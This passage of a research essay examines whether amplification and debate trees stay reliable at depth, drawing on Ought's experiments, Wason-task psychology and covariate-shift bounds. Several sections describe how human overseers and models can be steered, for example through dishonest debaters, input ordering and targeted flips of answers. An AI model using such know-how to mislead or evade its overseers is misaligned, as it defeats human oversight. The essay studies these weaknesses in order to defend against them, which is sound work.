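Ought didn't count the steps that nobody could answer without more context, but its analysis of the errors gives a rough idea of how common they were. With one choice of cutoffs, the judges accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. Ambiguous or figurative evidence contributed to three of the false acceptances, and ambiguous or indirect evidence to six of the false rejections, for a total of nine of the 49 trees, or 18%. This figure probably includes some evidence that would have puzzled even a reader of the whole review, and it leaves out cases where judges lacked context but guessed correctly.

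Some of the lost information was spread across the text. One review praised a film by describing, over a long paragraph, the small cruelties its main character puts up with until she snaps. The paragraph is clearly positive, but no single sentence in it conveys much about the film's quality. Wu and colleagues expected the same difficulty with novels. A growing love or resentment may show only in small details across many chapters, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme can vanish from the final summary even if every step is done correctly.

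The book model also made a mistake much like the judges' mistake about the activists. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. The system normally also gives the model summaries of earlier passages, but Wu and colleagues still describe such errors as a general weakness of their set-up.

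### What it costs to put the context back

The obvious remedy is to send more context down with each question. Wu and colleagues tried a version of this on a small scale, comparing two ways to answer a sample of 100 questions about books. In the first, the model summarised the book as usual and they checked whether the summary contained the answer. In the second, they added the question to every step of the tree and asked the model to answer it from the text it was given, or else to summarise anything relevant.

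The ordinary summaries clearly answered 10 of the 100 questions, and the trees that included the question clearly answered 29. Including partial answers and answers a reader could infer, the totals were 22 and 37. The researchers graded the answers themselves and the sample was small, but the improvement is large enough to suggest that the lower steps had been discarding information needed at the top.

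The second approach also has to run the whole tree again for every question. Suppose readers have 30 questions about one novel. An ordinary tree summarises the book once, in about 220 steps, and every reader can use that summary. Passing each question down its own tree takes about 6,600 steps in total, and the model gets a slightly different task in each tree.

This is Christiano's sharing condition in a working system. "Summarise this passage" is a subquestion of any question about the book, so it has many parents. Adding "looking for why the sisters quarrelled" leaves it with few parents, so the context that helps the model also reduces sharing.

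People who can choose how to work on a problem seem to spend effort on context. In a separate set of experiments, Ought had participants work on programming puzzles one after another, for ten minutes each, without requiring them to split the puzzles up. It seemed to help when participants used some of their time to organise the notes and restate the problem more simply for the next person. Across 281 attempts at 40 problems, they still solved only four, though some participants couldn't have solved such puzzles alone.

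Ought has also proposed a design called reflection, in which people could start a new branch to examine the questions above theirs, for example if they didn't know which unit of measurement would be most useful. Most questions could stay short because people would get context only when they asked for it, but the judge in the activist example wouldn't have known to ask.

### How often subquestions repeat

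One demonstration supports the hope that subquestions will repeat. It comes from Affable, a prototype built by Ought that records the steps a person takes to answer a question and repeats those steps whenever the same situation comes up. Its developer, Derek Elkins, used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language in which everything is a function. After he worked through the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two small expressions, Affable could evaluate every later expression without him, including calculations that never end.

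Pointers make this possible because if a person decides what to do without opening a pointer, the same decision applies to anything the pointer might contain. One recorded response can therefore cover an unlimited number of questions. For tasks of this kind, the number of different situations at the nodes stops growing, as Christiano's argument requires.

Elkins was carrying out a known algorithm, though. He chose the splits to cover every expression, and the lambda calculus has few enough rules for this to work. The demonstration shows that arbitrary computation can run on a small set of human responses, but not that people would arrive at a small set when splitting up a question about a consent form or a foreign policy.

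Nobody has counted repeats in the records of people splitting open-ended questions, but whole templates do repeat. The 207 steps in Ought's claim trees use only two templates, one for the 49 main claims and one for the 158 subclaims. The tasks in a book tree are all extremely similar, as Wu and colleagues point out, since each is a request to summarise some text, but the text is different almost every time.

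In some subjects, a task can be broken down using one repeated template. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, with 20 discs. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model chose one move, and the researchers took a vote among several calls. The shortest solution never repeats a position, but the same simple rule settles every move, so a model that has the current position needs to know almost nothing about the rest of the task.

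Film reviews have no such rule. Ought's judges answered the same two kinds of question repeatedly, but many of the steps were still complicated. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film makes political statements, criticises Chinese communism and had a politically charged reception, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. Together they sound convincing, but they leave out whether the reviewer was glad about the politics in particular. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

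Each of those subclaims is simple enough to check against a quote. The person combining the answers has the harder job of noticing that the subclaims don't together establish the claim. Ought listed complicated steps as a cause in eight of the nine trees where the judges accepted a false claim. It proposed splitting the steps further, which would need larger trees. Two levels were evidently too few to make the questions easy, and we don't know how many would be enough.

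### Questions about how to answer questions

The last question in the eye-surgery branch asked which part of an unopened passage to open first. Questions like this also appear in real trees, and they appear before depth 5. Ought credits Christiano and Saunders with a strategy for the judging games in which the judge always begins by asking the experts how to choose between the answers, then follows the method they give. In another strategy, the judge asks the experts which parts of each answer are likely to be misleading.

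Such questions are abstract, but they could also recur constantly because they apply equally well to album reviews and tax law, so testers could collect many replies to them. People seldom ask such questions of a stranger who may be trying to deceive them.

The players didn't settle on good strategies by themselves, although Ought had expected them to, given clear rules and feedback. Many of the strategies they tried suited only this game or its album reviews. So the questions in these trees depended partly on the rules of the experiment. Changing the reading limit or the number of questions allowed could change what people ask, even at the same depth.

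### Odd inputs near the top

In the book trees, the material least familiar to the model appeared towards the top. Every bottom step starts from a passage by a human author. Higher steps start from a string of summaries, and the model learned these steps from summaries that an earlier version of itself had written. Each round of training changes how the model writes, so at the higher steps it receives text that differs from what it was trained on. Wu and colleagues found that this effect was more severe later in a book and especially higher in the tree.

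Wu and colleagues didn't measure this systematically. Extra training on the bottom steps generally improved the summaries one level up, which fits the explanation but could also just mean that the higher level had better summaries to work from. The people who rated the summaries most often complained that the model confused characters and attributed one character's actions to another. Wu and colleagues thought that joining summaries together probably made this worse.

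Drift can also occur in the replies people read from below, which the distribution at depth d leaves out because it covers only the questions they receive from above. A person at depth 1 with an ordinary question may have to answer it from replies that no human conversation would produce. One earlier example is Christiano's 40-word description of what a six-word phrase might mean.

If this is common, then unfamiliar questions occur mostly at the bottom of a tree and unfamiliar replies mostly at the top. The bottom has far more nodes. In a book tree, only about 24 of the 220 steps work from summaries. A test that sampled nodes at random would therefore include few of those steps, even though one of them produces the final answer.

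The material at the bottom of a book tree is ordinary because it comes from a published novel, but someone at the bottom of an amplification tree may instead have a pointer and a fragment. In that case, both ends of the tree could be unfamiliar.

### How splits look when models or datasets supply them

Language models now break down far more tasks than people do, and people have written many example decompositions to teach them how. Both show which problems appear when somebody builds a system that does this, but not what a careful person would ask at depth 6.

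For the BREAK dataset, introduced in *Break It Down* (Wolfson et al., 2020), crowd workers turned more than 80,000 questions into numbered lists of steps. Later steps refer to earlier answers by number, so a step might be "the highest of #2". This step is meaningless on its own but works if a program fills in the earlier answer, and the same step could appear in thousands of different lists. Because the format required these references, they reflect the dataset's rules rather than how people naturally break down questions.

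Ought trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to split questions into subquestions. One of the training questions was how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a tiny frog. The human-written split has one subquestion about the volume of the frog and another about the volume of one of its cells. Both are in clipped, ungrammatical English, but each repeats the frog's full name, so anyone could look up the answer. Only the last line, "A1 / A2", which divides the first answer by the second, depends on the other lines. The model's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time, and Ought had to use a very rigid format to reach that rate.

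*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a commercial product in which a lead model gives parts of a research task to other models, which work in parallel. In early versions, the lead model gave short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. Some of the models misunderstood their task, and others repeated each other's searches. Anthropic then had the lead model state an objective, the form the answer should take, which tools and sources to use, and where the task ends.

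The instruction to research the semiconductor shortage was ordinary, yet it went wrong after a single split. The longer instructions make each task more specific to its parent, so two branches are less likely to share a task. Anthropic had good reason to accept this, since its system has one level of delegation and doesn't need subtasks to recur.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes another design, which stores a long text outside the model. The model writes code to search the text and passes selected pieces to further models. This resembles Ought's pointers, except that a program opens them. In the main experiments, the models that received the pieces didn't split them again, so this tree also had only one level.

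### What two or three levels can show

The evidence best supports the worry about fragments. Context was lost when experts at Ought split a case, when a fixed program cut up a novel, and when a model handed out research tasks. The fragments were usually worded so plainly that the person or model answering them didn't notice anything was missing. These losses happened after one to three splits, so they show that splitting loses context, but not whether the sixth split loses more than the first.

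Good evidence also shows that questions can become simple and repetitive, but it comes from tasks where somebody worked out the splits in advance. Elkins had an algorithm, Meyerson and colleagues had a puzzle with a known solution, and the book project had a program that cut text to length. In Ought's experiments with open-ended material, many steps stayed complicated, and we have no count of how often they recurred.

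Strange questions hardly appear. Nobody in these accounts reports a threat, a conversion or a meaningless string that changed someone's goals. Their absence is only weak evidence, because the trees were small and dealt with mild subjects (film reviews, novels and exam passages).

The surviving records are also a biased sample. Ought's oracles removed the subquestions that seemed least informative, and its later judging games followed only the branch that the experts chose. Both practices saved time but probably left out many routine questions. The claim trees may instead overrepresent routine questions, since Ought told its experts to pick claims that suit a two-level tree.

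We could still learn something about drift from shallow trees by counting their unfamiliar questions. In the earlier toy calculation, 34% of questions at depth 2 were unfamiliar when splitting mostly led away from ordinary questions. With the two rates swapped, the share would be 17%. A few hundred questions would be enough to distinguish these cases, and Ought has published all its claim trees, so anyone could start by sorting the subclaims into ordinary and unfamiliar ones.

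Predicting what questions look like at depth 6 also requires knowing how often unfamiliar questions lead back to ordinary ones. Shallow trees that start from ordinary questions contain very little evidence about this. Researchers could measure it by giving people questions that are already unfamiliar, such as fragments with unopened pointers, and recording what they ask next. This would require one split per question instead of a deep tree, but the result would apply at depth 6 only if people split questions there in much the same way.

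## Whether people judge unfamiliar questions worse

Unfamiliar questions deep in a tree make the tree less reliable only if people answer them worse than ordinary ones. Psychologists have compared people's answers to the two kinds of question for more than fifty years, mostly by giving logic puzzles to students and paid volunteers. "Worse" can mean that people make more mistakes, make systematic errors, or are easier for somebody else to steer.

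At depth 4 of the eye-surgery branch, a person has to judge whether passage B states a rule or only a recommendation. A person in a hurry may occasionally misread the passage, which adds mistakes in no particular direction. A person who thinks "should" always marks a recommendation will make a systematic error, because they will be wrong every time the document uses "should" for a binding rule. The answer is steerable if whoever wrote the passage can word it to get the reply they want.

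Voting among copies helps only with random mistakes. Somebody has to find and correct systematic errors, and preventing steering requires control over who writes the inputs. People who make many errors aren't necessarily easy to steer. Someone who answers by tossing a coin is wrong half the time, but an attacker can't push them towards a particular answer. But an attacker can easily exploit someone who gets only one question in 100 wrong, if the attacker knows which one.

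### The same puzzle with letters and with beer

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test of how people handle questions in an unfamiliar form in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks it. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, since the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant on its other side.

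Wason first gave this selection task to 128 students, and five got it right, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose only A.

Richard Griggs and James Cox, psychologists at the University of Florida, tried the task with a rule their students knew, that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age. They asked the students to imagine being police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar, with the cards standing for customers. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that 75% solved this version.

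In a companion study from the same year, summarised in InThinking's *Cox and Griggs (1982)*, 144 undergraduates each attempted three versions of the task, in one of six orders. Five students (3%) solved the version with letters and numbers, and 87 (60%) solved the beer version. In the third version, the rule was that a person wearing blue must be over 19. Nobody has ever had to enforce such a rule, but 62 students (43%) solved it. Some of them had just done the beer problem, which may have helped. Students who started with letters and numbers more often picked the cards named in the rule when they reached the other versions.

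*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments. The table shows its results in terms of the cards above. The percentages count only the four answers researchers report most often, so they overstate how many people were right.

| Kind of rule | Experiments | A only | A and 4 | A, 4 and 7 | A and 7 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, numbers and other abstract content | 104 | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
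| Everyday facts, such as how someone travels to a city | 44 | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| What people may or must do | 80 | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

Everyday content raises the share of correct answers by only ten percentage points. The large improvement comes with rules about what people must do, which also change the task from testing whether a rule is true to finding someone who might be breaking it. *A cheater-detection module?* draws the same contrast between rules that describe and rules that oblige. The beer version is easier partly because the task is different, so familiarity doesn't explain the whole gap.

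Experience seems to matter for some rules. In 1972, British participants did well with a rule that resembled a real British one about the postage on sealed envelopes. According to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, Griggs and Cox failed to reproduce this with American students. It also reports a 1981 study by Golding, run after Britain had dropped the postal rule. In that study, the rule helped older people who had used it but not younger ones.

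A person at a node who gets a strangely worded question could therefore try turning it into a familiar kind of task. For example, they could change "Is it true that every patient with dry eyes was excluded?" to "Which of these patients might the trial have admitted by mistake?" Suggesting this in a briefing seems promising, but participants in these studies were given the familiar wording, so the results don't show whether people would come up with it themselves.

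### Time, training and smaller questions

The people in these experiments were mostly students working quickly, but amplification calls for someone careful. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on whether care helps in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. They gave new versions of the selection task to 985 people in Britain, who had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess was right one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance. After seeing the first results, the researchers offered the last 360 participants an extra 50p for a correct answer, but this made no clear difference.

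People who took longer did better. The slowest 15% spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, whereas a high-bandwidth overseer has at least 15 minutes. These slow participants beat chance when the rule was realistic but not when it was arbitrary, though there were too few of them to rule out a small benefit on arbitrary rules. Participants also set their own pace, so the slow group may have contained more careful people.

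General training helps less than we might hope. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians answered the arbitrary version correctly less than half the time. Wason tried explaining, with examples, that the rule doesn't work in reverse, but very few people then gave the fully correct answer. A longer briefing on this exact puzzle would surely work, but designers would have to know which puzzles to include.

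With amplification, a person could instead split the puzzle and send out one question per card, such as "Could the other side of the 7 break the rule?" The same study suggests that people would handle these questions well. In an easier task, participants completed sentences like "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", where the logical answer contradicts what everyone knows. Accuracy was high, and the researchers found no significant effect of content, even when the sentences were about made-up things such as kleegs and feps.

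Unfamiliar content generally hurts performance more on hard problems than on easy ones. If splitting questions makes them easier as well as stranger, people may therefore still do well at the bottom of the tree. But the difficulty may just move up a level, because whoever splits the question in this puzzle has to remember to ask about the 7, the card most people overlook.

"No significant effect" is also a weak guarantee for a large tree. The first 625 participants answered one of these easy questions each, or about 200 people per version. Even a perfect score from 200 people would be compatible with an error rate of 1%, which adds up quickly over thousands of nodes. (The 1% is arithmetic.)

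We also can't use the selection task to estimate how much drift would raise the failure rate. It became famous because so many people fail it, and researchers would have done little research on a puzzle that everyone solved in every version.

### Wrong answers that people share

Nearly four in five of Wason's students gave one of two wrong answers, so they weren't choosing cards haphazardly. In a later experiment described by Ragni and colleagues, 191 of 351 people gave one of those two answers, out of 16 possible ones.

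A vote makes this worse. Suppose we pick three of Wason's students at random and go with the majority. At his rate of five in 128, the chance that at least two are right is about 0.4%, compared with 4% for one student alone. If each person is right 64% of the time, as in the last row of the table, a vote of three is right about 70% of the time. Voting therefore widens the gap between the familiar and unfamiliar versions. (These sums assume three different people answering independently. Copies of one person would tend to agree even more.)

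Ragni and colleagues also tested whether people decide about each card separately. They measured the entropy of the answers in each experiment, which is lower when answers are more predictable, then simulated the experiment 10,000 times with each card chosen independently at its observed rate. The real answers were more predictable than the simulated ones, averaging 1.32 bits against 1.42 for abstract rules and 1.06 against 1.21 for rules about what people must do. So people seem to use some strategy to decide about several cards together, for familiar and unfamiliar rules alike, and for some familiar rules the strategy happens to give the right answer.

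Psychologists don't agree on what the strategy is. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories and called this embarrassing. Researchers even disagree about the right answer. Crupi and Girotto (2014) point out that the classical solution depends on reading the rule as applying only to the four cards. Outside the laboratory, rules usually cover many more cases than we can inspect. Someone who wonders whether eye surgery causes dry eye would sensibly start with people who had the surgery and people who have dry eye, rather than the millions whose eyes are fine. This is roughly equivalent to turning over the A and the 4.

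On this reading, people go wrong by applying a good everyday habit to a question it doesn't suit. The same could easily happen at a node, since a person without the context may not know whether a rule covers four documents or four million patients. The error would be systematic, but a sentence of context could prevent it.

Each person in these experiments answered only once. Different people made the same mistakes, which is good evidence of a common cause, but it doesn't quite show that one person would repeat a mistake if asked afresh, as each copy in a tree would be.

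### Familiar content can mislead

Many people accept this invalid argument: all surgeons wash their hands, and some people who wash their hands play the piano, so some surgeons play the piano. It is invalid because the hand-washers who play the piano needn't include any surgeons. The same flaw is obvious if "play the piano" is replaced with "are toddlers".

People tend to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. In a 1983 study by Evans, Barston and Pollard, described by Lampinen and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if they found the conclusion believable. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in their own participants. People paid more attention to whether an argument was valid when its conclusion contradicted their beliefs, so in this respect strange content improved their judgment.

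This helps the case for deep questions, particularly in meta-execution. A person who sees "all {a} are {b}, and some {b} are {c}" can't be misled by what they know about surgeons. However, participants leaned slightly towards calling arguments about made-up words valid, although they still showed some sensitivity to the logic. Hiding the content removes one source of error, but results from the selection task suggest that people may then use other shortcuts.

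Believable conclusions might also just make people more willing to say "valid", without making them worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, discuss earlier work suggesting that the apparent loss of this ability came from using the wrong statistical model.

Suppose, for example, that a judge accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones. In the usual model of such decisions, the judge has a feeling about each argument's strength and accepts the argument if that feeling passes a threshold. If we lower the threshold until the judge accepts 90% of valid arguments, they also accept 61% of invalid ones, although their feelings are as informative as before. With equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, the overall error rate rises only from 31% to 36%, but accepted invalid arguments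 go from half of the errors to more than four in five.

If belief bias works like this, it adds few mistakes but makes people much easier to steer, and it does so with familiar content. A designer who looked only at the total number of mistakes would hardly notice the bias, but someone trying to get a bad argument accepted would gain a lot by attaching a believable conclusion.

People can also misjudge familiar political questions. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans a table of results to interpret. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same numbers were about a ban on carrying handguns, answers split along political lines, most widely among those who were best with numbers. Attempts to replicate that last finding have had mixed results. Everyone in the study had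 heard of gun control, but their experience with the subject did not prevent the political split.

Experiments on AI oversight have found the same problem. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Judges were more accurate after two AI systems argued opposite sides than after a single system advised them. Judges with mainstream views benefited more than sceptical ones, so better procedures can help biased judges without making them equally accurate.

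These results are more worrying for a careful, briefed person at the top of the tree, who sees the whole question and may have opinions about it. The same person answering a fragment about sample sizes further down has less to be partisan about.

### Practice, feedback and odd cases

Experts often judge difficult things well without being able to explain how. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying flaws in human judgment, and Gary Klein had studied people such as firefighters whose quick decisions turn out well, but they largely agreed when they worked together in 2009. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that learning from experience requires immediate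 and accurate feedback.

This suggests that familiarity is only a rough guide to how well people judge a question. Someone can answer "How strong is that argument?" every day for years and never find out when they were wrong. An unfamiliar question about an unopened pointer could be easier to learn to answer well, if designers knew the right answer and told the person immediately. So we should ask whether anyone could have learned from past answers to a deep question, as well as whether it has come up before.

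Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but a person at a node can also reason step by step, write notes and consult further copies. Their conditions therefore apply mainly to the parts of the work that people can't reduce to steps, such as noticing that something is missing. People could practice on short, fixed messages with known answers, but mostly not on the abstract questions about argument strength or time preferences, and a careful briefing doesn't supply the missing feedback.

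Philosophers have argued at length about unusual questions because they use our judgments about imaginary cases as evidence. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Edouard Machery argues that we should mostly stop doing this, because these judgments vary with things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of presentation or the background of the person answering. He blames the fact that many of the cases are unusual and separate things that normally go together. For example, pushing a man off a bridge normally makes things worse overall, so we have little practice at judging a case where it saves five lives.

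Amplification also separates considerations that people usually weigh together. A planner usually judges a bus route's speed, cost and fairness together, but someone further down the tree may have to judge its fairness with everything else held fixed. If Machery is right about why people judge some unfamiliar questions poorly, they will sometimes judge these separated questions poorly for the same reason.

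In defense of such cases, Timothy Williamson argues that we judge imaginary cases with the same abilities we use on real ones, so doubting our judgment of imaginary cases may lead to doubting judgment in general. Many of the cases are also fairly ordinary. Anyone could read the right time from a stopped clock, and they would then have a true belief but arguably not know the time. The empirical evidence is mixed. Machery and his colleagues found in *Gettier Across Cultures* that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States tended to agree on cases of this kind. Joshua Knobe has since argued that intuitions about philosophical cases are surprisingly stable across groups of people and across situations.

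Agreement is evidence against the idea that people answer more or less at random in unusual cases. It doesn't show that their answers are right, since Wason's students agreed on wrong answers.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of paired moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as those of other academics and the public. One pair contrasted pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley with diverting the trolley towards him. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. These results count against another defence, that trained philosophers judge these cases better than the public does.

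In a 2015 follow-up, they asked some participants to pause and think about different versions of the case before answering, but this did not reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they specialised in the issue, or had a settled view on it, were affected too. These participants were much closer than first-year students to the kind of person amplification needs, because they were experts answering short written questions with time to reflect.

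The philosophers already knew the trolley cases well, though, so the results show that years of exposure don't remove order effects when nobody can tell philosophers which answer is correct. They don't show that unfamiliarity causes these effects. The results are also a simple example of steering, because whoever sets the order of the questions has some influence over the answers. A tree is partly protected if each copy sees one question and remembers nothing else, but when a person reads several replies before answering, the order of those replies could still affect the answer.

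### Steering with ordinary material

A message can influence someone's answer without being bizarre. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained AI models to influence people's choices in three simple laboratory tasks, then tested the models on new volunteers online. In one task, 157 people chose repeatedly between two squares. In another, 139 people had to press a key for some shapes and not press it for others. In the third, people decided how much money to entrust to a partner, with 209 facing a model trained to earn as much as possible and 155 facing one trained to make the outcome fair.

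The models shifted people's behaviour in the intended direction in all three tasks, though only slightly in the task with shapes. The tasks used coloured shapes, smiling faces and small sums of money, so people could be exploited without seeing anything strange. The models influenced people through what each person saw and when, which a filter for unusual wording would not catch.

The results apply only partly to a node. Participants made many quick decisions in a row and learned from the outcomes, whereas an overseer answers a written question and can reason about it. The closest parallel to the participants is an overseer who asks a subquestion, reads the reply and then asks another, because whoever controls the replies controls what the overseer learns. Using a fresh copy of the overseer for each step would break up this sequence.

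Copies create a different problem because every node in an amplification tree is the same target for influence. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested two models on a simulation of human players, the one trained to influence a standard learning algorithm had much less influence than the one trained on human data. Influence seems to work best when it is fitted to its target, so influence fitted to one copy could work on all of them.

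Arguments in ordinary language have also misled human judges in oversight experiments. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes earlier OpenAI experiments in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous wording or with long arguments whose flaws were hard to find. OpenAI's researchers proposed a form of cross-examination to deal with the ambiguity. AISI notes that later experiments with human debaters haven't used it, and calls for a test of whether the benefit holds up.

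The agenda also raises the related question of whether a small change in the input will produce a drastically different answer. Oversight schemes of this kind assume it won't. AISI asks for experiments with people to check this, and says it knows of no earlier work. Researchers could run such a test on an amplification tree's questions by rewording them slightly without changing their meaning. If answers to fragments changed more often than answers to ordinary questions, that would be direct evidence that people are easier to steer on strange questions. So far, the evidence shows only that people can be steered on ordinary ones.

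People may also judge familiar questions badly. AISI worries that people who check a long stream of almost entirely harmless material will struggle to stay alert for rare failures. Someone who has answered 500 sensible questions about bus timetables may not read the next one closely, though an odd question might regain their attention.

### The same errors in language models

Trained models would answer most nodes, so human weaknesses matter partly because models can learn them from people. Lampinen and colleagues gave their puzzles to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. Like people, all the models judged arguments more accurately when the content supported the logic. These models are several generations old, but the researchers saw similar effects in early Gemini models.

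Models and people also tended to fail on the same individual arguments, even after the researchers controlled for the type of content. A model that checks a person's work on such questions is therefore a less independent check than it appears. On the selection task, however, the larger models generally did better than people, and when they were wrong, they were less likely than people to pick the two cards named in the rule. A model could be a useful check there because its mistakes differ from a person's.

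Models sometimes did much better when asked to write out their reasoning before answering. On the selection task, one strong model had relied heavily on content, but writing out its reasoning made it fairly accurate even with arbitrary rules and made-up words. This worked best when the examples in the prompt showed exactly the reasoning required. Many newer models write out their reasoning by default, so they may have less trouble with unfamiliar content than these results suggest.

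Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the shared pattern. Models may copy people's mistakes from the text they train on, or they may learn to favour believable conclusions, as people do, because these are more often true in most situations. Amplification adds another way for models to pick up human errors, since it deliberately trains them to reproduce the answers people give at the nodes. If those people make a systematic error on some kind of fragment, the model will learn it as the correct response, and writing out the reasoning might only reproduce the faulty steps.

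Models may also be easier to steer than the people they imitate. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that small changes to a picture, chosen to fool a machine, also shift what people see in it, but affect machines far more. The study used only pictures, and the ratio may differ for text. If something similar holds for written questions, an attacker could mislead the models in a tree even after people had tested every wording on a careful overseer and found nothing wrong.

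## Which questions the error rate should be measured on

A designer who wants to build an amplification tree from copies of a careful person will usually know how often that person answers ordinary questions wrongly. Suppose the rate is one in a million. Whether we can infer anything about depth 6 from this rate depends on how the questions there compare with the ordinary ones.

### What a good record can limit

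As before, D₀ is the distribution of ordinary questions, D_d is the distribution at depth d, and e(q) is the chance that the person goes wrong on question q. Suppose no question is more than W times as likely at depth d as among ordinary questions, so that D_d(q) ≤ W · D₀(q) for every q. Multiplying both sides by e(q) and adding up over all questions gives

Σ D_d(q) · e(q) ≤ W · Σ D₀(q) · e(q).

The left side is the error rate at depth d, and the sum on the right is the ordinary error rate. The deep rate is therefore at most W times the ordinary one. If the person makes one error in a million ordinary questions and W is 1,000, the rate at depth d can be as high as one in a thousand. A tree with 15,625 questions at depth 6 might then contain about 16 errors at that level, although the ordinary rate would lead us to expect 0.016. (These figures, and the other sums below that name no source,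 are arithmetic.)

The rate reaches this limit only if all the person's errors fall on the questions that have become most common. If the errors are unrelated to drift, the rate stays at one in a million. We can't tell from the ordinary record alone which case applies.

If the questions at depth d never come up outside a tree, D₀(q) is zero for all of them and no value of W satisfies the condition. The person could then have a perfect record on ordinary questions and still get every deep question wrong. If only a share u of the deep questions never comes up ordinarily, and the rest are at most W times as common as usual, the error rate at depth d is at most u plus W times the ordinary error rate. With u at 59%, the share of unfamiliar questions at depth 6 in the earlier toy calculation, this limit is too weak to be useful.

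Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines it as a change in how often each input occurs, while the relation between input and output stays the same. The ratio D_d(q)/D₀(q) is called the density ratio, and much existing research assumes either that it has a fixed upper limit or that it is known exactly. For an amplification tree, whether the ratio has such a limit is one of the main points in dispute.

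The other half of the definition can fail too. An office worker might ask a colleague, "Does passage B state a rule or only a recommendation?", and hand over the whole document. A person at a node could receive the same words without the document. The wording is equally common in both places, but the person at the node is more likely to answer wrongly. We could repair the bound by counting everything the person can see as part of the question, but then the two questions would be different, and we would learn nothing about the node's version from the office worker's.

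If we knew the density ratio, we could in principle estimate the deep error rate from ordinary questions alone, by weighting each error by how much more common its question is in the tree than among ordinary questions. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes the same correction for testing models. The correction works badly when the weights are large. Suppose a kind of question makes up one in 100,000 ordinary questions but one in 100 at depth 6. A sample of 10,000 ordinary questions has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind, and if one does turn up, it counts as a thousand questions. In practice the ratio also has to be estimated, and *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) reports earlier findings that such corrections can be fragile even when the shift seems minor. It would be simpler to draw the test questions from the tree.

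Christiano's random process µ comes close to doing this. His complexity measure for a distribution is the logarithm of W, with µ in place of D₀. If the top questions come from µ, each level at most doubles W, so W is at most 64 at depth 6. An error rate of one in a million on µ would therefore limit the rate at depth 6 to 64 in a million, a far stronger guarantee than any ordinary record gives.

### A person as an oracle at the leaves

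Geoffrey Irving has worked on the same problem for debate. In a forum comment, he describes both amplification and debate as ways to speed up a very large computation that would otherwise require following every branch. In amplification, that full computation is the tree itself. Safety then depends on whether every slightly altered version of the full computation is safe, and on whether training produces one of those versions. If people are systematically biased, the first condition can fail however well training works.

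*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) models the person as an oracle, a component that a computation, M, can query but not inspect. M usually queries the person at the leaves, the questions at the ends of branches. The person's answers can vary, so M has to query often enough to overcome the noise. Where the person is systematically wrong, M has to find other questions that avoid the error. Irving says this demands a lot of M, and he proposes starting with a simpler computation that would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, and then adding protection against a limited number of systematic errors in unknown places.

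The protection assumes that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution ν. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob chooses a classifier that rejects at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from ν. Whenever a rejected question comes up in the computation, Bob may replace the person's answer with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up under every set of errors of that size. Irving is less sure what happens when their power is limited.

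Some trees tolerate many more errors than others. Take a tree with five subquestions per node, where every answer is yes or no and each node adopts the majority answer. If all 15,625 answers at depth 6 are "yes", changing the result requires flipping three replies out of five at every level, which takes 729 answers, or 4.7% of the bottom level. But if an answer is on the winning side of a three-to-two split at every node between it and the top, flipping that one answer changes the result.

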